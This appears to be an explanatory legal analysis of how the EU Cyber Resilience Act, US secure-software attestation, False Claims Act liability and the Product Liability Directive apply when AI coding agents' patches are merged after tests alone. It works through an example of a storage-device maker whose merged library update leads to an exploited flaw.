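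By mid-2026 the Commission was still preparing a programme and had not published a draft. In February it circulated a survey by Germany's cybersecurity agency and the Free Software Foundation Europe on how programmes could work, according to an email reproduced in Zimmermann's thread *CRA updates* (2026). In its open-source strategy of 3 June, the Commission promised to "expedite" the work. It had hired outside help, according to the annexes to its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). A week later, it told its expert group that it was waiting for a contractor, Null Point Studio, to deliver its final report and would then decide on the next steps. It is not yet known whether the foundation will have a programme to join in 2028.

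Almost anyone could pay for an attestation. Recital 21 mentions the software's developers, manufacturers that build it into their products, users, and public administrations. The storage company could therefore pay for an attestation of the foundation's library. Open-source organisations that signed the Eclipse Foundation's *Joint Statement* in April 2026 want manufacturers to pay the projects directly. They propose several levels of attestation, including a free basic level, and say that a project without a higher level should not be presumed insecure. Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that payment could become a "compliance tax" that makes unfunded projects look unreliable whatever the quality of their code. A free basic level would reduce that risk, but manufacturers might still expect the paid levels.

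The content of an attestation is also undecided, which matters a great deal for a project with unattended merges. An attestation for version 4.1 of the library would be little use for version 4.2.0, which contains the agent's patch. An attestation about the foundation's merge rule would last longer, but it could be accurate and still unhelpful. For example, "Every change passes our tests" was true on day 0, but the storage company would have learned more from an attestation that every release passes a published set of hostile archives.

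In its strategy, the Commission separately promises to support efforts to make AI-generated open-source code more secure, because fast development may introduce many design flaws. The strategy doesn't connect this promise to Article 25, so it's unclear whether a future programme would cover who reads the patches.

### US federal attestation since 2021

For about four years, US policy moved towards one standard statement from every company that sold software to the government. It then turned back.

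| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 | Told NIST to write guidance on secure development, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow it |
| 14 September 2022 | OMB memorandum M-22-18 | Let agencies use covered software only after its producer had attested to secure practices |
| 9 June 2023 | OMB memorandum M-23-16 | Amended M-22-18 |
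| 11 March 2024 | CISA's common form | Gave producers one form for all agencies |
| 16 January 2025 | Executive Order 14144 | Called for attestation to become part of federal procurement rules |
| 6 June 2025 | Executive Order 14306 | Withdrew that instruction |
| 23 January 2026 | OMB memorandum M-26-05 | Rescinded M-22-18 and M-23-16 |

GSA's copy of the attestation form, *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), explains the steps up to 2023, and CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) gives the release date. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry took the 2025 withdrawal as a sign that the Trump administration disliked the form.

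OMB's director explained the final step in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), writing that the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep an inventory of its software and hardware and develop an assurance policy that suits its own risks. It may ask for the common form, write a contract that entitles it to an SBOM on request, or draw on the SSDF. Requirements now vary between agencies, so a company has to read each contract.

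Under a footnote in the common form, an attestation also binds the producer for future versions of the product until the producer tells the agency that its practices no longer conform. M-26-05 doesn't mention forms that companies had already signed, so those attestations may still be in effect. A company that signed in 2024 and turned on auto-merge in 2026 should check whether its statement is still accurate, and tell the agency if it isn't.

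The form's approval expires on 31 March 2027. Unless the government renews it, an agency buying the storage device in 2028 would have to obtain the same commitments another way, such as through the contract.

### What a company can sign if agents merge after tests alone

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, must sign the common form, so an AI agent can't. The signer attests that, to the best of their knowledge, the company "presently makes consistent use" of the listed practices. The statement covers code that the company develops itself, not open-source components, but the company must attest to the steps it takes to limit the risks of using those components.

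The table uses the numbering in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). Its last two columns apply the commitments to a company that lets agents merge any patch that passes its tests.

| Commitment | Can the company sign? | Evidence it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Separate and protect development and build environments | Yes, if agents that write code can't control the build system | Each agent's permissions |
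| 1(b) Log, monitor and audit access | Only if this includes agents and merge bots | Records of their accounts and keys, with regular checks |
| 1(c) Enforce multi-factor authentication and conditional access | Needs more evidence, because agents usually log in with a key | Short-lived keys with narrow rights, and an explanation for the agency |
| 1(d) Document and minimise risky software in these environments | Needs more evidence, because a coding agent may itself be risky software | A list of agents and what they may install |
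| 1(e) Encrypt sensitive data where practicable | Yes | Proof that agents' session logs don't expose passwords |
| 1(f) Monitor operations and respond to incidents | Yes | Alerts that cover what agents do |
| 2 Make a good-faith effort to secure its own code and components, using automated tools or comparable processes | Not if the tests check only whether the software works | Security scans of both |
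| 3 Maintain provenance as far as feasible | Yes, if it keeps the records it can | Merge logs, agents' session logs and build records |
| 4 Check for vulnerabilities with automated tools or comparable processes | Not if the tests check only whether the software works | A list of the security checks |
| 4(a) Run these checks continually and before every release | Yes, if no merge or release can bypass them | Results for each release |
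| 4(b) Have a policy for vulnerabilities found before release | Yes | A rule for blocking releases, and any exceptions |
| 4(c) Run a vulnerability disclosure programme and deal with reports promptly | Yes | Dates of reports and replies |
| Tell agencies if it stops using these practices | Yes, if somebody is responsible for noticing | A record of changes to the merge rule |

None of the commitments requires a person to read each change. Commitments 2 and 4 refer to "automated tools or comparable processes", and the form's appendix links both to the SSDF practice that lets a company choose between human review and automated analysis. A company could therefore merge every patch without human review and truthfully sign the whole form, as long as its automated checks look for security flaws.

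"Tests alone" can also mean tests of whether the software works. A company that runs only those tests couldn't truthfully make commitments 2 and 4. The word "consistent" also matters, because a company whose merge bot skips the security scan whenever it takes longer than ten minutes isn't using its scanner consistently.

Under the old policy, a company that couldn't make a commitment could still seek a sale by listing the missing practices, explaining how it reduced the resulting risks, and giving the agency a plan with deadlines. It could also submit a report from an approved outside assessor instead of signing. An agency that still uses the form could accept either, and both are better than a signature the company can't support.

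### Vouching for a process or for the absence of flaws

A company that signs the common form attests that it followed a process. If the storage company scanned every release but its scanner missed the file-name problem, its statement would be true even though the device was vulnerable. The company would be making a false statement if it had skipped its scans for a year, even if its firmware turned out to have no flaws.

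The statement "this firmware contains no vulnerabilities" would have become false when the company's agent merged the library update, however careful the company had been. Nobody can honestly sign that statement for a large piece of software, whoever wrote the code. If a customer asks for it in a contract, the company should offer instead to state that it knows of no exploitable vulnerabilities and to describe the checks it ran.

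The EU declaration covers both the product itself and the handling of vulnerabilities. The standard is appropriate security, so a hidden flaw doesn't automatically make the declaration false, but a missing safeguard against a well-known attack may.

A company that signs a statement only about how its software was made can still be liable for flaws in that software. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over products it had sold to US agencies. According to Health Law Advisor's *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities* (2025), the government alleged that the software itself had vulnerabilities. The government also alleged that Illumina lacked an adequate product-security programme and that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines.

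### Liability for a false statement

The Illumina case arose under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The government generally has to prove that:

1. the company made a claim for government money, or caused someone else to make one;
2. the claim, or a statement supporting it, was false;
3. the company knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth;
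4. the falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay.

Unattended merging makes the third element especially important. An executive who signs the common form without asking how code enters the product can't safely rely on the phrase "to the best of my knowledge", because reckless disregard satisfies that element. Engineers will often know how the code gets in, and the act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf for a share of any money recovered. Crowell & Moring's *Hardening Software Security* (2025) reports that the case against Illumina began with one of its former directors.

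The 2026 policy change gives companies an argument on the fourth element. They can argue that a false answer could hardly have mattered, because OMB itself called the attestation process unproven. This argument is weaker if an agency has since chosen to ask for the form, because that choice suggests the agency cared about the answer.

LOGZONE, a defence contractor, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations over cybersecurity requirements in its Navy contracts, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* (2026) describes a $2,042,518 settlement by Honeywell Aerospace, announced that September, over similar requirements in a Defense Department contract. Neither case concerned AI-written code, and because both companies settled, no court decided whether they had broken the law.

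Such cases are still a small part of the government's work under the act. HaystackID's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* reports nine cybersecurity settlements worth more than $52 million in the 2025 fiscal year. That is less than 1% of the $6.8 billion total in Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026). One of the nine involved a contractor that took nearly a year to correct its cybersecurity score, and did so only after receiving a subpoena. A company that discovers its merge bot has been skipping scans should therefore correct its statement quickly.

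A wilfully false answer on the common form can also be a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which covers false statements to the federal government.

In the EU, Article 64 of the CRA sets a fine for giving an authority or assessment body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is €5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and larger fines apply to other breaches. The provision doesn't mention knowledge or intent, so it could cover careless answers as well as lies.

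Suppose an authority asks the storage company how it checked the library update, and an agent drafts the reply from the company's written policy: "A developer reviews every update." If the log shows that a bot merged the update four minutes after it arrived, the reply is wrong. The company is responsible for that reply, just as it is for code its agents write. Somebody should check such replies against the logs before sending them.

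### Whether attestations are only paperwork

Neag makes the fullest case against signed attestations. He argues that the US forms "did not measurably improve security outcomes", encouraged symbolic compliance, and moved blame towards people who had no part in decisions about the product. An attestation will also probably be out of date by the time a manufacturer uses the component. He would prefer projects to publish machine-readable data, such as automatically generated SBOMs, build records, and notices of which known vulnerabilities affect a product.

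Neag gives too little evidence for his claim about outcomes. CISA released the common form in March 2024 and OMB dropped the requirement 22 months later, which left little time to measure outcomes. His point about age is stronger, particularly for a repository where agents merge patches every day. But the notice of known vulnerabilities he proposes instead would, like a database search, have missed the file-name flaw before day 60.

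The best reply to Neag is that a signature makes a particular person answer for the process. After an unattended merge there is no reviewer to question, but somebody decided that passing tests was enough to merge a patch. An executive who has to sign a statement about that decision has a reason to ask what the tests cover. If the statement is false, the government also has something definite to prove.

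The signer may know little about the code. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* notes that earlier drafts required a chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, while the final form also accepts a designee. This could help if the designee runs software development, but it could also let a company choose someone who won't ask questions. The government estimated that each form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which isn't long enough to investigate how a large company merges code.

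The case for signatures is much stronger for the storage company than for the foundation. The company chose its merge rule, profits from the device and can pay for better checks. Volunteers cannot control how manufacturers use their library. Neag objects that the sample supplier agreement in CEN's draft standard could create "phantom liability" by marking suppliers as responsible for tasks that open-source maintainers never agreed to do.

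Even without an attestation, the foundation could publish its merge policy so that the storage company knows which checks it has to make itself. At the company, the person who controls the merge settings could sign a short internal record for each release, listing the security checks that ran and any that the bot skipped. The executive who signs the EU declaration or a statement for a US agency could then rely on that record.

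## Responding when the flaw is found or exploited

When attackers start to exploit the missing file-name check on day 60, the storage company must send its first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attacks. If a researcher had privately told the company about the flaw a week earlier, the company would have had to fix it but not report it to any authority. The reporting deadline therefore depends on when the company learns of the attacks, which is hard to establish if only its agents have seen the evidence.

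### Discovered flaws and exploited flaws

Under the CRA, a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers must report these vulnerabilities even if no patch exists yet. A researcher who tests a device in good faith isn't a malicious actor, so their findings don't trigger a report.

Manufacturers must still deal promptly with vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, but the Commission accepts that their first response may be a published workaround or advice to turn a feature off, rather than a patch. If the product never runs the vulnerable code, the repair can wait for the next regular update.

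| What the storage company learns | Fix the device? | Report to the authorities? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher has found the missing check | Yes, without delay | No |
| The library has a flaw in code that the device never runs | It can wait for a regular update | No |
| Attackers are using the missing check against the company's devices | Yes, urgently | Yes |
| Attackers are using it against another company's device | Yes, urgently, if its own device is vulnerable too | Unclear |

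The last case is unclear because the definition refers to exploitation in "a system", which could be anyone's, while recital 68 describes attacks that use a flaw in the manufacturer's own product. If the storage company confirms that the same attack works on its devices, it would be wise to report. Under Article 17(4), the "mere act of notification" doesn't increase liability, but the company can still be liable for the flaw itself.

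### The reporting deadlines

Article 14 sets separate deadlines for exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware; lists the member states where the product is available, if known | Within 24 hours of becoming aware; also states whether the company suspects a malicious or unlawful act |
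| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware; describes the product, the flaw, the attack and what users can do | Within 72 hours of becoming aware; gives an initial assessment and what users can do |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available; covers severity, impact, the repair and anything known about the attacker | Within one month after the company submits the 72-hour notification; covers severity, impact, the likely cause and the measures taken |

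The first two reports are due "without undue delay", so a company that has all the facts after three hours shouldn't wait until hour 23. The 72 hours also start when the company becomes aware, not when it sends the early warning. The final report on an exploited vulnerability has no fixed date until a fix or mitigation exists, but the authorities can ask for a progress report in the meantime.

An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. An example is a break-in at the company's build server that lets an attacker add code to the firmware.

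The attacks on day 60 arguably meet both definitions, because attackers exploited a flaw and took over devices. Article 14 doesn't settle whether one event needs two sets of reports. It makes sense to report the exploited vulnerability first, describe the hijacked devices in that report, and ask the authorities whether they want a second one.

Each report goes simultaneously to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the member state where the company makes most decisions about its products' cybersecurity. That CSIRT passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. It also gives national authorities the information they need to enforce the CRA, so a report about the storage device could lead to questions about the company's merge rule.

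The company must also tell affected users about the vulnerability or incident and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the CSIRT can. The Commission lets manufacturers limit technical details to the users who need them. This works better for a factory control system than for a storage device owned by thousands of people the manufacturer doesn't know.

In exceptional circumstances, the first CSIRT to receive a report may delay sharing it with other countries. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform* (2026) refers manufacturers to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 for the conditions. In the podcast interview *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson*, Bressers (2026) strongly opposed embargoes on flaws that attackers are already using, because users can benefit from workarounds and signs of compromise before a fix exists. His objection is convincing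 for warnings to users, but the delay in Article 16 only covers sharing between authorities and does not suspend the company's duty to warn its users.

### The reporting platform since September 2026

Companies submit these reports through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, which opened on 11 September 2026. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, the platform is available only in English and has no programming interface for filing reports automatically. In an interview with Bressers, Thompson described the platform as a web form with thirty fields and suggested drafting the answers in a separate document.

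An agent can help prepare those answers, but a company should plan for a person to submit them. Each representative needs a personal EU Login account with multi-factor authentication. ENISA advises companies not to register on the reporting platform itself until they have something to report, since registration takes only a few minutes with an EU Login account. The storage company should therefore set up EU Login accounts for at least two people in advance. Colleagues can see each other's submitted reports but not their drafts, so a person taking over the next shift can't continue a colleague's unfinished report.

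Some other details could cause trouble during an attack:

- If a company selects the wrong CSIRT, its report may be invalid and it may have to submit it again.
- If the platform is down, the company must wait and submit the report when it returns. It can contact the CSIRT directly in the meantime, but this doesn't replace the report.
- The platform's 72-hour counter shows a deadline 48 hours after the early warning. A company that sends its warning at hour 4 will see a deadline of hour 52, which is 20 hours too early. If it sends the warning late, at hour 30, it will see hour 78, which is six hours after the legal deadline.

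ENISA plans to correct the counter. An upgrade on 20 October changed how companies invite backup representatives, among other things, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. ENISA's FAQ has no figures on reports received, so it is too early to judge whether the platform helps the authorities respond to attacks.

### When a company becomes aware

The CRA doesn't define "becoming aware". In the Commission's reading, a manufacturer must assess a suspicious event immediately, and becomes aware when, after this initial assessment, it has a reasonable degree of certainty that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The Commission aligned this test with the one for personal-data breaches.

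Suppose a customer emails the storage company at 9:00 to complain about strange files. At 15:00 an engineer reproduces the attack and finds the same malicious archive on two other customers' devices. The company becomes aware at 15:00, so its early warning is due by 15:00 the next day. It doesn't need to know who the attackers are or how many devices they have reached.

If nobody opens the email for four days, the company can argue that it had no certainty until then. The argument is risky because the Commission expects an immediate assessment, and an authority could treat the four days as undue delay. It is not settled how the test applies to a company that never started its assessment.

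The company needs its own record of when it became aware. At launch, the platform didn't record this time for exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. A useful record would show when the first alert arrived, who assessed it, what they found and when they reached their conclusion.

### Warnings that no human read

When a company relies on agents and scanners, a log that no employee has opened may contain evidence of a flaw. Whether the company then counts as knowing about the flaw matters for the reporting deadline and for the ban on releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

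Suppose the storage company's review agent had noted before the release that the library update removed a check on file names, but the bot merged the update anyway. The note couldn't start the reporting period, even if the chief executive had read it, because it contains no evidence of an attack. The note could still mean that the company released a device with a known vulnerability.

The Commission considers a vulnerability known once it is listed in a major public database, even if nobody at the company has seen the entry. In its March 2026 draft, the Commission adds that a manufacturer may learn of a flaw in other ways, including through its own "internal testing and analysis".

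There is a good argument that the agent's note counts too. The company chose to have an agent examine its code and would probably show an authority the agent's clean reports as evidence of careful testing, so it would struggle to dismiss a report that found a problem. But a company normally knows things through its people, and an agent isn't a person under the CRA. The Commission also writes of the manufacturer having "been made aware" of a flaw, which could mean that a person has to receive the warning.

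The content of a warning should matter more than whether anyone opened it. If a scanner produces 300 vague warnings for each release, most of them false, it would be unreasonable to say that the company knows of 300 exploitable vulnerabilities. But if an agent has built an archive that overwrites a system file on a test device, its log records a demonstrated flaw. A company that ignores that log for a month has a weak excuse, and has arguably also failed to test its product effectively.

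The same reasoning applies to attacks. An agent that monitors devices might log an unusual program on one of them, which is only a suspicious event that somebody needs to assess. But if the agent then finds the same program on 40 devices and traces it to the missing file-name check, it has done what the Commission calls an initial assessment. The Commission lists telemetry (data that products send back to their manufacturer) among the ways a manufacturer may become aware of exploitation, but it doesn't address whether a human must read the result.

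| Evidence | Does it start the reporting clock? | Is the flaw known for the release ban? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee has confirmed the flaw but found no attacks | No | Yes, if attackers could use it in practice |
| An employee has confirmed attacks | Yes | Yes |
| A public database lists the flaw, with no mention of attacks | No | Yes, on the Commission's reading, after a short time to check |
| Unread scanner warning with no proof | No | Unsettled, but probably not |
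| Unread agent report that demonstrates the flaw | No | Unsettled, but probably yes |
| Unread agent report that establishes attacks | Unsettled, but probably yes | Unsettled, but probably yes |

The "probably" entries are inferences from the purpose of the rules, because neither the CRA nor the Commission's published position directly addresses an AI agent's findings that nobody has read. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a careful company should count the 24 hours from when the agent reached its conclusion, even if nobody opened the log until later.

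It should also ensure that reports rarely go unread. An agent that can demonstrate a flaw should block the release and alert a named person, including at weekends. If that person decides the agent is wrong, they should record why.

### Telling the maintainer and sharing the repair

Article 13(6), as Springlex reproduces it, requires a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. This applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw or the maintainer is a volunteer with no duties under the CRA. The article sets no deadline in hours, but it requires the report "upon identifying" the flaw, which leaves little room for delay.

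If the manufacturer writes a repair for the component, it must share the code or documentation. In March 2026 the Commission described what it expected:

- The manufacturer reports flaws in the component itself, in the version it uses. It doesn't have to report a problem that arises only from how it combined the component with other code.
- It shares the repair in a form that the maintainer can easily check, such as a pull request, under a compatible licence. It follows the project's own rules on security fixes if there are any.
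- The maintainer doesn't have to accept the repair.
- There is no duty to report if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer maintains a fully separate copy.

The storage company should first write to the foundation's private address, because a public pull request would show other attackers where the flaw is. If the foundation has adopted the model policy, a person at the company must also read the repair before submitting it. The company doesn't have to contact every other manufacturer that uses the library, so those companies depend on the foundation to warn them.

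### When a steward must report

Stewards must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 December 2027, as ENISA confirms. Under Article 24(3), this duty applies only to the extent that a steward is involved in developing the software. The foundation hosts the library, merges patches and publishes releases, so it is clearly involved. An organisation that only manages a project's trademark and collects donations probably isn't.

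Stewards must also report severe incidents that affect systems they provide for development, such as an attack on the foundation's code repository or build server, and tell users about them. As worded, Article 24(3) doesn't require stewards to tell users about exploited vulnerabilities in the software. But saying nothing to companies that use the library would be hard to reconcile with the foundation's cybersecurity policy, which must promote sharing such information.

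Article 24(3) applies Article 14(1) to stewards but doesn't mention Article 14(2), which contains the 24-hour, 72-hour and 14-day limits. A steward could therefore argue that it must report but has no fixed deadline. ENISA tells stewards to meet the same deadlines as manufacturers, and the foundation would be foolish to rely on this argument during an attack.

The outside developer doesn't have to report anything. Under Article 15, anyone may report a vulnerability voluntarily without taking on additional obligations. As of October 2026, the platform didn't accept voluntary reports, so a developer who wanted to report had to contact a national CSIRT directly.

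### Repairing an agent's flaw with another agent's patch

With owners losing files, the storage company may rush to ask an agent for a fix and ship whatever passes the tests, which would repeat the process that caused the flaw. 1Password's tests showed that agents' security fixes often fail, and this flaw is easy to repair badly. For example, a patch might reject names that contain "../" but still accept a full path to a system folder. That patch would stop the attackers' current archive, but they could have a new one working the same day.

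The bad repair could then spread, because Article 13(6) would require the company to send it to the foundation, whose bot merges anything that passes the tests. Other manufacturers' bots would adopt the new release, perhaps within minutes because it is labelled as a security fix, and every product that uses the library would then have a new unread patch in place of the old one.

The safest repair is probably to restore the code that the agent's patch removed. The library would unpack files more slowly, but its maintainers already know how the old code behaves. They should still check that later changes don't depend on the faster version. Before release, the repair should pass tests against the full set of hostile archives, and somebody who understands file paths should read it. Turning off unpacking for a few days would give the company time to do this properly.

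### The first two weeks in the storage-device example

Day 60 is a Sunday, and the next day is a public holiday in much of the EU. Article 14 makes no exception for either. This timeline assumes that the company has an engineer on duty and that the foundation can confirm the flaw the same evening. All times are in the same time zone.

| Time | Storage company | Foundation | Outside developer |
|---|---|---|---|
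| Sunday 30 April, 08:00 | The monitoring agent finds an unknown program on several devices and alerts the engineer, who starts an assessment | No duty yet | No duty |
| 14:00 (hour 0) | The engineer reproduces the attack, so the company is now aware. It records the time and evidence, and stops releasing devices with the vulnerable firmware | No duty yet | No duty |
| 16:00 (hour 2) | Reports the flaw privately to the foundation and includes the malicious archive | Starts its own assessment | No duty |
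| 18:00 (hour 4) | Sends the early warning and tells owners not to unpack archives until an update arrives | Confirms the flaw and the attacks, which starts its own clock | Should keep the agent's session log and answer the foundation's questions, but the CRA doesn't require it |
| Monday 1 May | Early warning due by 14:00; already sent. Searches its SBOMs for other affected products | Early warning due by 18:00 | Should check whether the agent sent similar patches to other projects |
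| Tuesday 2 May | Tests the foundation's repair in its firmware | Releases version 4.2.1 with the check restored, and warns users of the library | No duty |
| Wednesday 3 May | 72-hour notification due by 14:00 | 72-hour notification due by 18:00 | No duty |
| Thursday 4 May | Releases the firmware update free of charge, with advice for owners | Traces the flaw to its commit and reviews its merge rule | No duty |
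| Sunday 14 May | Final report due, counting from the workaround of 30 April | No new duty | No duty |
| Tuesday 16 May | Continues to support owners | Final report due, 14 days after version 4.2.1 | No duty |

Under Article 14, the company's final report is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. The advice to stop unpacking archives may qualify as one. The company could argue that the 14 days began with the firmware update, which would make the report due on 18 May, but counting from the earlier advice is safer because a late report can lead to a fine.

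The same caution applies to the first deadline. If the monitoring agent had already traced the unknown program to the missing check at 08:00 on Sunday, an authority might count the 24 hours from then. The company sent its early warning ten hours later, so it would have met the deadline either way.

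## Fines and compensation

Even after the storage company has reported the attacks and repaired its device, an authority can order it to do more and can fine it. The CRA gives the owners who lost files no share of that fine, so they have to claim compensation from the company separately, mainly under the Product Liability Directive. The company's conduct, including how it merged code, largely determines the fine, but compensation under the directive depends on whether the device was defective, however carefully the company worked.

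### What an authority can order

Each member state chooses one or more market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale. Articles 52 to 60 of the CRA, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, set out their powers. An authority can demand the internal documents it needs to assess how a company designs, develops and repairs a product. These would include the merge rule and related logs.

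If an authority has good reason to think that a product presents a significant cybersecurity risk, it must check the product against all the CRA's requirements. If the product fails, the authority must require the company to bring it into compliance, withdraw it (stop it reaching new customers) or recall it (take it back from owners). The company must then correct every affected device it has sold anywhere in the EU.

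The storage company's firmware update of 4 May probably does most of what an authority would demand. Boxed devices still in shops have the old firmware, though, so the authority could tell the company to update them or take them back.

If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the device. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, which then have three months to object. Without an objection, the measure counts as justified and the other states must act in their own markets. If somebody objects, the Commission has nine months from the notification to decide.

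Authorities can issue some orders even if no attack has occurred. Under Article 58, an authority must require a company to correct formal breaches such as incomplete technical documentation. A company that hasn't documented how it controls the risks of unattended merging could receive one of these orders even if its products had no known flaws. Under Article 57, an authority can order measures even for a product that complies with the CRA, if the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers, for example, people's health or safety.

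Authorities also run "sweeps", in which several countries check the same kind of product at once, sometimes by buying it under a cover identity. ENISA can propose a sweep based on the reports it receives. Six storage device manufacturers reporting the same library flaw in one week would be an obvious reason to propose one.

### How large a fine can be

Article 64 sets three maximum fines. Each is a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

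| Breach | Maximum | Turnover of €200 million | Turnover of €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security requirements in Annex I, or the duties in Articles 13 and 14 | €15 million or 2.5% | €15 million | €25 million |
| Other listed duties, such as those on the EU declaration, technical documentation and access to documents | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €20 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | €5 million or 1% | €5 million | €10 million |

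For the company with a turnover of €200 million, 2.5% is €5 million, so the fixed sum of €15 million applies. For the larger company, 2.5% is €25 million, so the percentage applies. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above €600 million for the most serious breaches and €500 million for the others. The fixed sums are therefore harsher on smaller companies. A fine of €15 million is 7.5% of the first company's turnover, and more than the entire turnover of a company with annual sales of €10 million.

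The highest maximum fine applies to most of the duties that affect merging, including the risk assessment, due diligence on components, effective testing and the 24-hour report. Refusing to hand over merge logs would fall under the second-highest maximum.

An authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what harm it caused, the company's size and market share, and any earlier fines for similar breaches. The storage company reported on time and released a repair within four days. But it sold a device without testing it for a well-known attack, and some owners lost their files. The CRA's product security requirements don't apply until December 2027, so no authority has yet fined anyone under them, and any estimate of the likely amount would be a guess.

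Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, but on a plain reading, Article 64's fines for late reports don't apply until 11 December 2027, because the article isn't among the provisions that start early.

### Who is exempt from fines

Authorities can't fine an open-source software steward for any breach of the CRA. They could order the foundation to improve its cybersecurity policy, but they couldn't fine it under Article 64 for ignoring that order.

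Small firms get a much narrower exemption. A company with fewer than 50 employees, and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. It can still be fined for a late 72-hour notification or an insecure product.

The relief for small firms in Article 64(10) may contain a drafting error. In the copy on cyberresilienceact.eu, it makes an exception to "paragraphs 3 to 9", but the fines for late reports are in paragraph 2. An authority could therefore argue that the relief has no effect. A court would probably reject that argument, because the exception refers to the 24-hour deadline and would otherwise be pointless. A small company should still check the official text for a correction before relying on it.

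### Whom an injured owner can sue

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lists software as a product. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so it covers a device that first goes on sale on 9 December.

| Party | Can the owner of a device sue it under the directive? |
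|---|---|
| Storage company | Yes, including for a defect in the library it built into the firmware |
| Importer or authorised representative | Yes, if the storage company is outside the EU |
| Warehouse and delivery firm | Only if the storage company is outside the EU and has neither of these in the EU |
| Shop | Only if no responsible business in the EU can be identified and the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
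| Foundation | No, as long as it develops or supplies the library non-commercially |
| Outside developer | No, for the same reason |
| Suppliers of the two agents | Not as makers of the device or the library |

EU law can treat an online marketplace like a shop if it meets certain conditions. An owner might also argue that a coding agent was itself a defective product, but this would be difficult because the owner never used the agent and two organisations chose to merge its work without reading it.

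Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The exclusion protects the foundation but not the storage company, which is liable for defective components it integrates, whoever made them. It would affect owners mainly if the company went bankrupt, because they would have no commercial maker of the library to sue instead. Member states are allowed, but not required, to compensate people in that position through a public scheme.

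The directive's exclusion may not match the CRA's, because its articles have no equivalent of the CRA's exemption for non-profit organisations that sell open-source software. If the foundation offered a paid edition, it could therefore remain a steward under the CRA but face claims as a manufacturer under the directive.

### What damage counts

Only natural persons can claim, for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
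- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that aren't used for professional purposes.

The wording treats mixed use differently for property and data. A laptop used for both work and family is covered, because only *exclusively* professional property is excluded. The rule on data doesn't include the word "exclusively", so if a freelance designer puts a holiday photograph on her business website and then loses the file, the company could argue that the photograph was in professional use and that it owes her nothing.

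The directive also covers harm to data only if the data is destroyed or corrupted. If the attackers copied an owner's photographs and left the originals alone, the owner would have to rely on data protection law or some other claim.

Compensation covers all material losses resulting from the damage, such as the cost of recovering files, but it covers non-material losses, such as distress, only as far as national law allows. National laws already differ on this, among other points, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Small claims become easier because claimants no longer have to bear €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

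### Proving that the device was defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, any recall, and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". A home storage device that lets a stranger's archive overwrite other files would probably fail this test. A product isn't defective merely because a better version or an update appears later, so the company's 4 May repair doesn't by itself prove the claim.

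The owner has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is hard for someone who can't see the code, so the directive makes it easier in several ways.

Once an owner has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if proportionate, to present it in a form that people can understand. The company's public warning about archives would help the owner show plausibility. The disclosed evidence could include merge logs, test results and the agent's report on the update. If the company withholds the evidence, the court presumes that the device was defective.

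The court also presumes a defect if the owner shows that the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage. The directive treats destroyed data as damage, so the company would have a weak argument if it claimed that a flaw that only destroys files has nothing to do with safety. The Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* also list cybersecurity requirements among the factors that decide whether a product is defective.

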